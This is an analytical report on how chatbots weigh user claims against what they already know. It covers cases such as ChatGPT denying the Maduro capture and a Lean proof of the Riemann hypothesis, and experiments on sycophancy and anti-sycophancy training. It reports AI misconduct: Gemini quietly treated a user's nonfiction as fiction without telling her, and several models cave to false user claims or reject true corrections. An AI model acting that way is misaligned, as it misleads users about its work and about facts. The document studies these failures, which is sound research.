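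Even that can fail. The same review mentions a programmer who found that Gemini doubted the date in many coding sessions, sometimes despite its own web searches. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair describes asking it to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. In its written reasoning, the model decided to treat her nonfiction as a "purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. It then returned its edits without telling her it had done so.

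An earlier version, Gemini 2.5, shows that a model can apologize without correcting its error. In April 2025, a user reported on Google's developer forum, in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, that the model had attributed the dates in his files to a clock error. When he questioned this, it replied that he was absolutely right, but then placed 3 April 2025 about a year in the future.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

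Early on 3 January 2026, the United States struck Venezuela and announced that it had captured President Nicolás Maduro (Garcia Cano and Toropin, Associated Press, 2026). Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, found no credible support for the premise and suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's model handled the question correctly.

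That version of ChatGPT had a cutoff of September 2024, sixteen months before the raid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such a capture in those months was one in a thousand, and that people are 50 times more likely to ask about one if it has happened. The question alone then raises the probability to about 5 per cent. ChatGPT would have been right not to believe it yet, but a 5 per cent chance doesn't justify a flat denial, especially when a search could settle the question in seconds.

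Wired called the wrong answers expected behaviour for models with old training data, and Marcus also blames systems stuck at the time of their training. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disagrees. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames the automatic routing that decides when to search. Marcus got correct answers a couple of hours after reading about the failure and supposes that OpenAI had patched it. Both accounts could be true, since a patch could have changed the routing. Either way, the training cutoff explains why the model did not know about the raid, but not why it was sure there had been none.

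Perplexity's answer did date its information to late 2025. A user could have drawn the right conclusion from that date if the rest of the answer had not suggested that they had fallen for a hoax. The company told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent less computation on the answer.

Chatbots had some reason to distrust users' evidence here. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* showed, using a watermark detector, that several viral photographs of Maduro under guard were fakes made with Google's AI tools. A chatbot shown one of them should have rejected the photograph but kept an open mind about whether Maduro had been captured. People make fake pictures of both real and invented events, so a fake is little evidence of whether the event took place.

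### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Its truth is fixed, but whether anyone has proved it can change once, and did in November 2026. A user who told a chatbot in October 2026 that someone had proved it was wrong, but the same claim was correct in December.

A model with a 2025 cutoff has good reason to doubt both users. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 166 years, which suggests a chance of about 0.006 a year that someone proves it, though a rate taken from history ignores improvements in method. False reports of a proof were common, and some looked respectable. In *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*, Fabricius (2021) told users of Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, that an Indian expert committee had found a proof correct after a long review. A mathematician replied that people had known of its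 error for years. A bare report that the hypothesis is proved might have a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise the probability from 0.006 to only 0.018.

The events of November were different in kind. On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They checked that Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, states the hypothesis properly, that Alpöge's code compiles, that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and that the proof is valid.

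Each of these checks catches errors that the others would miss. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output file, which rules out a faulty build on one machine. But they were all running the same software, so a bug in Lean could have misled them all. Checkers written separately, in different programming languages, dealt with that risk. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the release that two of them, nanoda and con-leche, had accepted the full proof. Every checker would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so two other tools compared the theorem's statement with Mathlib's.

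The claim that a proof had been checked in Lean was not enough by itself. Logan (2025) had offered the Lean community a formalisation of the hypothesis that compiled and contained no "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing step. Logan did not claim the result was final and invited others to try to break it. Code can pass both tests and still prove a different statement, or declare as an axiom what it was meant to prove. Sutherland therefore also confirmed that Alpöge's main theorems depend only on three standard axioms.

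Thousands of users who repeat news of a proof give a model very little more evidence than the first user did, because all their reports trace back to the same proof and its checks. The proof and its checks are exceptionally strong evidence, however. A user who names the author, the date and the certifying body might supply a likelihood ratio of 200, enough to raise a probability of 0.006 to about 0.55. A hoaxer can easily invent such details, so they are useful mainly because a model with a search tool can look them up.

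### The philosophers' dispute over disagreement

Philosophers have argued for two decades about what people should do when an epistemic peer, someone equally well informed and competent, disagrees with them. Conciliatory views require both sides to move towards each other, while steadfast views allow at least one side to keep its position.

David Christensen gives the standard conciliatory example in *Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News* (2007). Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43 and the other gets $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. Neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake this time, so each should become much less confident in their answer. It doesn't help if one of them goes back over their sum in memory and finds it convincing, since the other finds theirs convincing too.

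Adam Elga adds an argument about track records in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). In his example, two equally good judges of horse races compare verdicts after each race but never learn the official result. If one of them favours her own verdict whenever they differ, she will come to think she was right in most of their disagreements and is therefore the better judge. It would be absurd for her to conclude this without checking a single result.

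Elga's rule is that, on learning of a disagreement, people should be as confident that they are right as they would have been beforehand, had they imagined a disagreement of just this sort. It applies to unequal parties as well as to peers. Take a question with two possible answers, which a model gets right 95 per cent of the time and a user 80 per cent, with independent errors. When they disagree, the model is right with probability

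$$\frac{0.95\times0.20}{0.95\times0.20+0.05\times0.80}\approx0.83$$

The model should keep its answer but with less confidence. On events after its training cutoff, the model might be right 60 per cent of the time and the user 90 per cent. The same formula then gives a probability of 0.14 that the model is right, so it should change its answer.

Thomas Kelly objects that conciliation discards the evidence the two sides were arguing about. He argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that someone who has weighed the evidence correctly need not change their view merely because a peer has weighed it wrongly. *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) develops a milder position, the total evidence view, which counts both the original evidence and the peer's opinion. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2, one person says 0.2 and the other says 0.8. Splitting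 the difference moves both to 0.5, which gives good and bad reasoning equal weight. Kelly accepts that the independently formed opinions of many peers can outweigh the original evidence.

Elga's rule suits recalled facts better. A model may assign a wrong date as much confidence as a right one, so it can't tell when to apply an instruction to hold firm whenever it has judged correctly. But developers can measure how often the model is right when users contradict it. Kelly's case is strongest where the model can redo the reasoning explicitly. If a thousand users say that 91 is prime, the model can multiply 7 by 13 to show that it isn't, and the number of users who disagree doesn't weaken that result.

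The philosophers also disagree about how much weight to give the number of people who agree. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A follower would agree with the guru whether he was right or wrong, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's word.

Jennifer Lackey replies in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence: Why Numbers Matter* (2013) that real people who depend on a common source seldom accept whatever it says. They may choose the source with care, watch for signs that it is wrong, and take responsibility for what they believe. If a hundred doctors accept a finding from one trial, each could have rejected it, and some would have if it had contradicted what they saw in their patients. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than the trial alone.

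Lackey is right that dependence comes in degrees, and Goldman's formula can accommodate her point. A careful follower is more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one, so the ratio for each additional believer is above one. But users who pick up a popular mistake about Australia's capital have taken little such care. A model should give weight to their number only if it has some reason to think they would have noticed if the claim were false.

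### Choices between agreeing and refusing

A model that doubts a user's claim can often check it. Let *p* be the probability that the model's present answer is wrong, *L* the cost of giving a wrong answer and *c* the cost of a search that would settle the matter. Searching is worthwhile when

$$pL>c$$

If a wrong answer is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary search, the model should search whenever its chance of error exceeds 1 per cent. In the Maduro example, that chance was 5 per cent. A claim can therefore be worth checking even when the model has strong reason to doubt it. CJR notes that searches use resources and slow the answer down, which gives companies a reason to limit them.

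When a model can't search, it can ask where the user learned the claim. An answer such as "I saw it on the parliament's website" gives the model evidence to weigh, and if fifty users gave the same link, the model could tell that they share one source. The question would be out of place for a fact about the user's own life, such as their manager's name.

The model can also state its cutoff. ChatGPT could have said that its information ended in September 2024, that it had no record of a US attack on Venezuela, and that one might have happened since. Adding a rough probability would be more informative. "Probably still open, but I can't rule out a recent proof" was a good answer about the Riemann hypothesis from a model without search, even in the week when that answer had become out of date.

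Finally, the model can accept a premise for one task. If a novelist wants Australia's parliament to be in Sydney, the model should write it that way. It should also answer a user who asks what would follow if Sydney were the capital. The model should state the assumption whenever the user might take the result as fact, and drop it when the task ends. Gemini, by contrast, adopted a premise Blair had not proposed when it edited her newsletter, and did not disclose it. That did little harm to the editing, but fact-checking based on the same premise would have been useless.

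### What the developers' rules ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and that it should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side.

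The new Spec also has a section on context, which covers memories, past conversations and material from tools (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the section is meant to help the model understand people's intentions and preferences. Users' statements are excellent evidence about those. But if a model remembers a user saying that Sydney is Australia's capital, that shows what the user believes, not which city is the capital.

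*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two passages relevant to the cases above. Under the first, the model should bring up relevant information and overlooked consequences but leave the decision to the user. If someone is determined to fly to Sydney to see parliament, the model should warn them clearly and then help with the flight. Under the second, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task shows signs of being a simulation or test. Otherwise, a model that thinks the current year is fictional would have an excuse to be careless.

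A user's authority to give instructions is separate from how much the user's claims count as evidence. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions by who gave them and gave tool output no authority by default. The model therefore did not have to follow instructions on a web page, but the page could still be the best available evidence that US forces had captured Maduro. Users could direct the model's work, but that authority did not make their claims about geography reliable.

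Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with an official body's position. Claude should admit when it doesn't know something and avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. It should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and tell people things they may not want to hear. These standards apply to sincere assertions, so writing a persuasive essay or playing a part in a story doesn't count as lying. The constitution also tells Claude to judge the sources in a conversation. Claude should trust an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and be suspicious of a poor website.

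Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character, but the two companies' documents give models much the same guidance on users' false claims. Getting models to follow it is the harder problem. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" among the rules of February 2025, yet an update two months later made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' written rules, uses the episode as an example of the gap between rules and behavior. In explaining the failure, OpenAI pointed to changes meant to take better account of users' feedback.

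## How a model combines a claim with what it already knows

When a user tells a model that Sydney is Australia's capital, the model's next answer depends on how strongly it favored Canberra beforehand and how persuasive the claim is. Recent experiments have measured these two influences separately. Many models give their own knowledge too little weight once someone contradicts it, and training that makes them harder to sway often makes them reject true corrections too.

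### The evidence-integration law

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe the effect of a single assertion with one equation. Let *v* be the answer that someone asserts and *y* a rival answer. The model gives them probabilities *q*(*v*) and *q*(*y*) before the assertion, and *p*(*v*) and *p*(*y*) after it. Then

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)}=w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)}+u$$

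The model's final log odds equal its earlier log odds times a weight *w*, plus an amount *u* contributed by the claim. Under Bayes' rule, *w* would be 1 and *u* would be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If *w* is below 1, the model discounts its earlier log odds merely because someone has made a claim.

To measure the weight, Kawada and Kellis gave arithmetic problems to nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. They recorded the probability each model gave to various wrong answers before anyone had suggested one. Then they told the model that a user or a calculator had arrived at one of those answers, and measured the probabilities again. The log odds after the suggestion rise nearly linearly with the log odds before it, and the slope is the weight. It was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models.

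As an invented example of what such a weight does, suppose an assertion deserves a likelihood ratio of 20. The table compares a Bayesian with a model that uses the same ratio but has a weight of 0.4.

| Odds of the claim before | Bayesian, after | Weight of 0.4, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 500 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 10 to 1 | 200 to 1 | 50 to 1 |

The first row covers a fact the model has learned well, such as Australia's capital. A Bayesian would still be almost certain of Canberra, but the other model gives Sydney a probability of one third, and with a weight of 0.3 it would rate Sydney as more likely. In the last row, the model already favoured the claim, and it ends up less confident than it should be. A low weight therefore makes a model give too much probability to claims that its prior knowledge contradicts and too little to those it supports.

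Rearranging the law gives the change in log odds, Δ:

$$\Delta=u-(1-w)\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)}$$

Calibrated resistance requires Δ to match the evidence. Even if the push is exactly right, the second term remains unless the weight is 1. In the first row of the table, that term multiplies the odds of Sydney by about 250, regardless of how good the evidence is.

The measured pushes were also large, from 7 to 36 in natural log odds. A push of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100, which can be reasonable, as with the name of a user's manager. If a source is right half the time and spreads its errors evenly over a thousand wrong numbers, a Bayesian would give its claim a push of 6.9. A push of 36 multiplies the odds by more than 10<sup>15</sup>, and no ordinary user or calculator is reliable enough to justify that.

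Both numbers depend on where the claim seems to come from. The weight on a model's earlier log odds was between 0.30 and 0.85 when a user stated the answer, but between 0.00 and 0.44 when the answer came as the output of a tool. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, kept 0.60 of its earlier log odds when the claim came from a user and none when it came from a tool. All nine models also accepted a wrong answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" it than when the user only said they believed it, with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. A user can write this without having used a calculator, and a model that trusts the wording will still give the claim extra weight.

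### Why plausible errors persuade most

Under the law, a wrong answer that starts with a higher probability also ends with a higher one, so a model is easiest to persuade of mistakes it was already likely to make. Kawada and Kellis confirmed this by comparing the wrong answer each model gave most often to a problem with other wrong answers about equally far from the truth. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own usual error 65 per cent of the time and the other wrong answers 6 per cent of the time. Two of Meta's Llama models, each with 70 billion weights, accepted their usual errors 99 per cent of the time and the others 63 to 66 per cent.

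This is partly sound, because a plausible claim needs less evidence than an implausible one. A Bayesian, with a weight of 1, would count that difference even more heavily, but would also consider how often the source makes that particular mistake. The answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. If people who get it wrong usually say 137, then hearing 137 is weak evidence that 137 is right, just as hearing "Sydney" is weak evidence about Australia's capital. A common error should therefore shift belief less than an odd one. The models did the opposite. Among those that weren't already accepting nearly everything, the odds of accepting a model's usual error were roughly two to four times what the error's prior probability would explain.

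This is likely to do harm when the claim is a popular misconception. Models learn from text in which people make these mistakes, so a model will often already assign a fair probability to a false claim that many users share.

A wrong answer can also help. On problems that the models almost never solved alone, a wrong suggestion close to the truth raised the share of correct answers from 0.4 to 15.6 per cent, perhaps because it showed roughly where to look. On problems that they solved 76 per cent of the time alone, the same kind of suggestion cut the share of correct answers to 22 per cent. A rule such as "always trust the calculator" therefore can't be best for every question. A better rule has to account for how well the model does without help, which was also the point of Elga's rule for disagreements.

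### Checking a claim without using the check

A model could avoid adopting a falsehood by checking a claim before accepting it. Kawada and Kellis tested this with three tasks. The model solved a problem unaided, judged whether a proposed answer was valid, and solved the problem with the proposed answer in its context.

The clearest results come from logic puzzles in which the solver must mark each of several variables true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. When twelve models were asked to solve these puzzles and given proposed solutions that broke at least one condition, they adopted the proposals 93 to 100 per cent of the time. When asked to judge the same proposals, with room to work through them, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B adopted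 every proposal when solving the puzzles, even though it rejected all of them when judging.

The rejection rates overstate how well some models can check a proposal. All the proposals in that test were invalid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have scored 100 per cent. Kawada and Kellis also tested the models on individual conditions, some of which held and some of which did not. Eleven models scored between 67 and 100 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The models were still much too good at checking for poor checking to explain why they adopted nearly everything.

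The tasks took place in separate conversations, so the models did not have their verdicts in front of them when they adopted wrong answers. They could have checked those answers but did not. In problems from physics and molecular biology, models adopted between 42 and 99 per cent of the wrong answers that they had rejected when judging them. They seldom used the space they had to work through a problem. Ten of the twelve typically wrote no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) allowed. Gemma-4-31B was the exception. On two of the tasks it adopted 45 per cent of wrong answers when it wrote least and 21 per cent when it wrote most.

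Measurements of models' internal activity suggest that information about whether a suggested answer is wrong can be present without affecting the model's answer. In sums and products, the last digit provides a quick check. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, so 138 can't be right. Using only internal activity, a simple classifier identified whether a suggested number had the right last digit with 84 per cent accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B and 75 per cent for Gemma-4-E4B. Kawada and Kellis then altered that activity along the direction that distinguished right last digits from wrong ones. Gemma's acceptance of suggestions rose from 37 to 53 per cent over the range they tried, while Llama's answers hardly changed.

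A similar gap appears when users mention a falsehood while asking for something else. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements in several languages. Some prompts asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for study resources about it or a professor asked for academic papers. Most of the models objected less often to the requests for material, and across all seven, only 65 per cent of replies to these requests contained any objection. Silence is weaker evidence of belief than repeating the statement would be, since the model may just be doing the task. But a student who receives the material without comment has some reason to think the statement is true.

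### One false claim from different sources

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) examines how much it matters that a claim comes from the user. The study tested four commercial models (GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic) on multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. Another model picked the most plausible wrong option for each question. The prompt then attributed that option to the user, an acquaintance of the user, an expert or a textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup tool.

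The models followed false claims whoever made them, but they followed credible sources far more often than the user. When the prompt gave a source's past accuracy as 20, 50 or 90 per cent, the models followed the source more often the higher the figure was. A user's report that a tool had returned the answer swayed most of the models nearly as much as the tool itself did. When the user and an external source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided more often with the more trustworthy source.

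An unsupported claim influenced the models more when the user made it than when the user attributed it to a friend or someone else without credentials.

### Overweighted evidence or a wish for approval

Researchers have usually attributed sycophancy to training on human ratings. People tend to rate answers higher when the answers agree with them, so the model learns to agree. Shapira and colleagues propose instead that a sycophantic model is right to revise its answers in light of new information but gives a user's unsupported assertions too much weight.

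These explanations lead to different predictions. If a model agrees in order to please the user, the same claim should have much less effect when someone else makes it. The model should also side with the user when the user contradicts a textbook, and it should agree less when the user can't see the answer. If the model is overweighting evidence, the claim's effect should grow with the apparent reliability of the source, and who reads the reply should not matter.

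The results on sources fit the second explanation better. To test the effect of an audience, Shapira and colleagues told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and might respond, and in the other that only an independent grader would see it. Both sets of instructions said the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted the answers by similar amounts in the two conditions.

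That result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions about who was reading. To check this, the researchers asked the models who would receive the reply. They also added a small game in which one option earned points only if the user received the reply, which gave the models a reason to use the information about the audience.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that a model agrees because it predicts that this will please the current user. Approval during training may still have contributed. A model that learned to agree because raters preferred it could keep agreeing even with no user to please, and would then behave the same in both conditions.

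The evidence explanation does not easily account for the results of another of the paper's tests. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, saw prompts in which the user only hoped that a certain option was right. A hope is no evidence about a question of science, yet on one set of questions it led Llama to give up a correct answer 58 per cent of the time and Qwen 74 per cent. Qwen gave way less often, 51 per cent of the time, when the user stated or hinted at a belief. The models may have taken the hope as an instruction to give that answer and followed it, which would be a third kind of behaviour. In any case, they were responding to something other than the strength of the evidence. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent sign that the mechanism behind factual sycophancy produces flattery about users' work or their moral choices.

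The two explanations are compatible if approval during training taught models to overweight users' claims. They still suggest different remedies. Removing the reward for agreement would address the cause, but a model that already overweights users' claims also needs to learn which ones deserve weight.

### Models that resist users also resist better sources

The most important comparison in Shapira and colleagues' study is between two Claude models. When a user endorsed a position, Opus 5 adopted it 21 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time. When a source that the prompt described as reliable endorsed the same positions, the rates were 27 per cent for Opus and 98 per cent for Sonnet. Opus would look much better than Sonnet on an ordinary test of sycophancy, but such a test would not show that Opus also seldom adopted positions endorsed by a source described as reliable.

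The model had first answered half the questions in this comparison wrongly, and on those the user or source gave the correct answer. A model that accepted every true claim and no false one would therefore have scored 50 per cent. Opus scored 27 per cent, so it accepted at most 54 per cent of the reliable sources' corrections, even if it accepted none of their false claims. Sonnet scored 98 per cent, so it accepted at least 96 per cent of their false claims.

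Following a reliable source is often justified even when the source turns out to be wrong, so Sonnet's 98 per cent rate may be defensible. Its 78 per cent rate for users is harder to defend, since it must have accepted at least 56 per cent of their unsupported false claims. Opus made the opposite error. Describing the source as reliable raised its rate by only 6 points, which suggests that it mostly kept its first answer whatever it was told.

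Differences between models could have many causes, so the researchers also changed the behaviour of individual models. They used system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation, to tell the models to be wary of users' claims. The models then followed users less often, but they also followed reliable sources less often, although the prompts did not mention other sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across the commercial models and 0.90 across the open-weight models, for which the researchers also tried altering internal activity.

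In a stronger test, Shapira and colleagues estimated which weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B contributed most to sycophantic answers and least to ordinary ones. They set 1,000 of each model's several billion weights to zero, choosing them by this estimate. On new questions, the rate at which Llama gave way to users fell from 57 to 38 per cent, and Qwen's fell from 51 to 29 per cent. Scores on general tasks changed little, and removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

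The sycophancy weights had been selected without examples of experts, textbooks or tools, but removing them made the models less responsive to those sources as well. When Llama's first answer was wrong and a reliable source gave the right one, the log odds of the right answer rose by 6.1 before the removal and by 2.9 after it. The researchers then searched separately for the weights that made a model follow reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 they found had also been selected for sycophancy, compared with about 1 per cent in a search based on recalling facts. So sycophancy and following reliable sources depend partly on the same weights, but training might still be able to separate them, because about two thirds of the weights were not shared.

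### Training against sycophancy

The obvious remedy is to train a model on conversations in which it keeps a correct answer under pressure. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how readily a model accepts corrections after this training in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They counted how often the model gave up a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one without evidence, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after receiving a note that supported the right one.

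One study tested two Llama models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four sets of questions, for sixteen combinations of model and question set. Its main method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better reply in each pair. Training only on resistance to pressure reduced how often the model gave in without evidence in twelve combinations. In nine of those twelve, the model also became worse at using evidence presented as a reference note, as the user's own claim, or both. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, where its rate of yielding fell by 33 percentage points but its rate of correcting itself after a reference note fell by 54.

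Training on both kinds of conversation together did better. On the same dataset, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 26 points and slightly improved its use of evidence. Joint training helped without a loss in nine of the sixteen combinations, and in the other seven it improved one measure but worsened another. It worked best for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, where it avoided a trade-off on three of the four datasets.

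Qwen3-8B yielded only 17 per cent of the time before training, compared with 50 to 74 per cent for the other models, but preference training on resistance made it yield more on all four datasets. A simpler method, training it to imitate only the good replies of both kinds, improved its results on three of the four. Evidently, a training method that helps a very compliant model can harm one that was already fairly firm.

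In these experiments, the evidence always supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would have received a perfect score for updating. The scores therefore can't show whether joint training taught the models to judge evidence or only to treat notes differently from objections.

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a severe version of the problem in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. They took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and had the user offer the correct answer, adding "I am not sure". The table gives the percentage of these corrections each model accepted.

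| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy examples | 35 | 27 | 47 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | 48 | 36 | 50 |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | 75 | 61 | 73 |
| SMART, the authors' own method | 72 | 65 | 80 |

After fine-tuning on examples of disagreement, the models accepted only 27 to 47 per cent of valid corrections. They accepted far more when prompted to think step by step, but mainly because they went along with users in general. When the question contained a user's error, Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly only 8 per cent of the time with step-by-step prompting, compared with 22 per cent with anti-sycophancy fine-tuning and 50 per cent with SMART.

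SMART first explores many lines of reasoning for each question, branching more where the model is less certain. It scores each step by how much it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer, then uses those scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model is therefore rewarded for progress towards the correct answer, whether or not the user agrees with that answer. On Mistral and Qwen, SMART accepted more true corrections than any other method in the table, and on LLaMA2 it came a close second to step-by-step prompting.

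Beigi and colleagues give no acceptance rates for the models before training, so their figures don't show how much of the resistance to correction came from the fine-tuning. The users in their test also admitted doubt and gave no evidence for their corrections. A model could reasonably reject such a correction on a question it usually gets right, even though the user was always right in this test.

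### Room to reason

A model that has to answer immediately can do little more than accept or reject an objection. If it can work through the question again, even an objection without evidence may lead it to find its mistake. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested this by letting models write replies of different lengths after a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

The table shows how often the models gave up right answers and corrected wrong ones after the challenge, and how much their overall accuracy changed. The short limit was 96 tokens for the Qwen models and 256 for OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The long limit was 1,024 tokens for all models. MMLU and ARC are collections of exam-style questions.

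| Model and questions | Right answers given up (%), short → long | Wrong answers corrected (%), short → long | Change in accuracy (points), short → long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 8.4 → 13.6 | 12.3 → 43.2 | −1.3 → +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 13.0 → 12.6 | 21.8 → 43.1 | −2.6 → +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 3.6 → 3.6 | 21.3 → 49.6 | −0.1 → +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 16.9 → 19.7 | 27.3 → 33.7 | +1.2 → +2.2 |

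When the models had room to reason, they corrected many more of their wrong answers, while the share of right answers they gave up changed much less. The improvement was clear for the Qwen models, but OLMo's gains were within the margin of error. On the ARC questions, OLMo's accuracy fell by 1.2 points even with long replies, also within the margin of error. It had initially answered 77 per cent of these questions correctly, so it had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

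Some of the gain probably has little to do with the user. Lee recorded the models' first answers without letting them reason, so they could first work the question out when they replied to the challenge. The experiment didn't include a comparison with models that reasoned at the same length without being challenged. It does show that a test with very short replies can make a model look worse at responding to users than it is.

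Lee also tried to reduce caving directly by altering the internal activity of Qwen3-4B. When the answer was read immediately, one setting cut caving from 6.1 per cent to zero, but it also cut the correction rate from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. The model had become more resistant to changing its answers, and its accuracy was unchanged. Other evidence suggests that caving and correction become separate tendencies once a model can finish its reasoning. Lee trained a classifier on internal activity to predict which wrong answers a model would correct. The classifier also helped to predict which right answers the model would give up, beyond what the model's confidence already showed, but only when replies were short.

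Reasoning doesn't help every model. Beigi and colleagues used almost the same challenge and found that step-by-step prompting made LLaMA2 and Mistral, both released in 2023, worse at keeping right answers, while Qwen2.5 improved slightly. An older or weaker model may use the extra text to argue for whatever the user said. Even Qwen3-4B, with 1,024 tokens for reasoning, abandoned 11 per cent of the right answers in which it had been at least 90 per cent confident, although the user had given no reason to doubt them.

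## Whether models mistake copies for independent confirmation

When a chatbot searches the web, several of the pages it finds may have copied the same claim from one source. In experiments published in 2026, many models counted such copies as extra evidence, and some were swayed more by reworded copies than by exact ones. Several recent models discounted copies well when the text stated where each report came from, but models that could identify a shared source did not always take it into account when judging the claim.

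### Copying in the news

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how much news outlets copy, using 200,000 English-language articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019. A program split the opening of each article into overlapping runs of five words and linked two articles from different outlets if they shared at least 60 per cent of their combined runs. It linked 18.9 per cent of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28 per cent of the full collection and so left out the matches for many copies.

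To see why the texts matched, the researchers labelled 150 linked pairs with an AI assistant's help and checked a subset by hand. Of these pairs, 52 were news agency stories, 40 were articles shared between papers with the same owner, and 31 came from syndication, press releases or an aggregator. The other 27 were false links between pages that shared only standard text, such as a login notice. Removing such text raised the detector's precision to 97 per cent and left the overall share of copied articles at 18.9 per cent.

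A news agency story usually carries a credit that a reader or model could detect. Articles shared within a newspaper group are harder to recognize as copies, because each paper prints them under its own name.

### How four models judged reprints

Metales and colleagues then showed four models short news reports about invented people and asked whether the claim in them was true. Each report gave an outlet's name and one sentence, such as one saying that Ta Tasken was born in Lima. The table shows the percentage of the 80 false claims that each model accepted. For the last two columns, the models also saw a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

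| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 different wordings | 3 copies and note | 10 copies and note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 55 | 44 | 34 | 74 | 51 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 78 | 50 | 97 | 82 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 86 | 85 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Because the models had no way to tell true claims about invented people from false ones, they accepted both at nearly the same rates. Accepting a false claim was therefore not in itself a mistake in reasoning, and the relevant measure is how much the extra copies changed each model's answers. With three copies instead of one report, phi4 accepted 55 more of the 80 false claims and dropped none that it had accepted with one.

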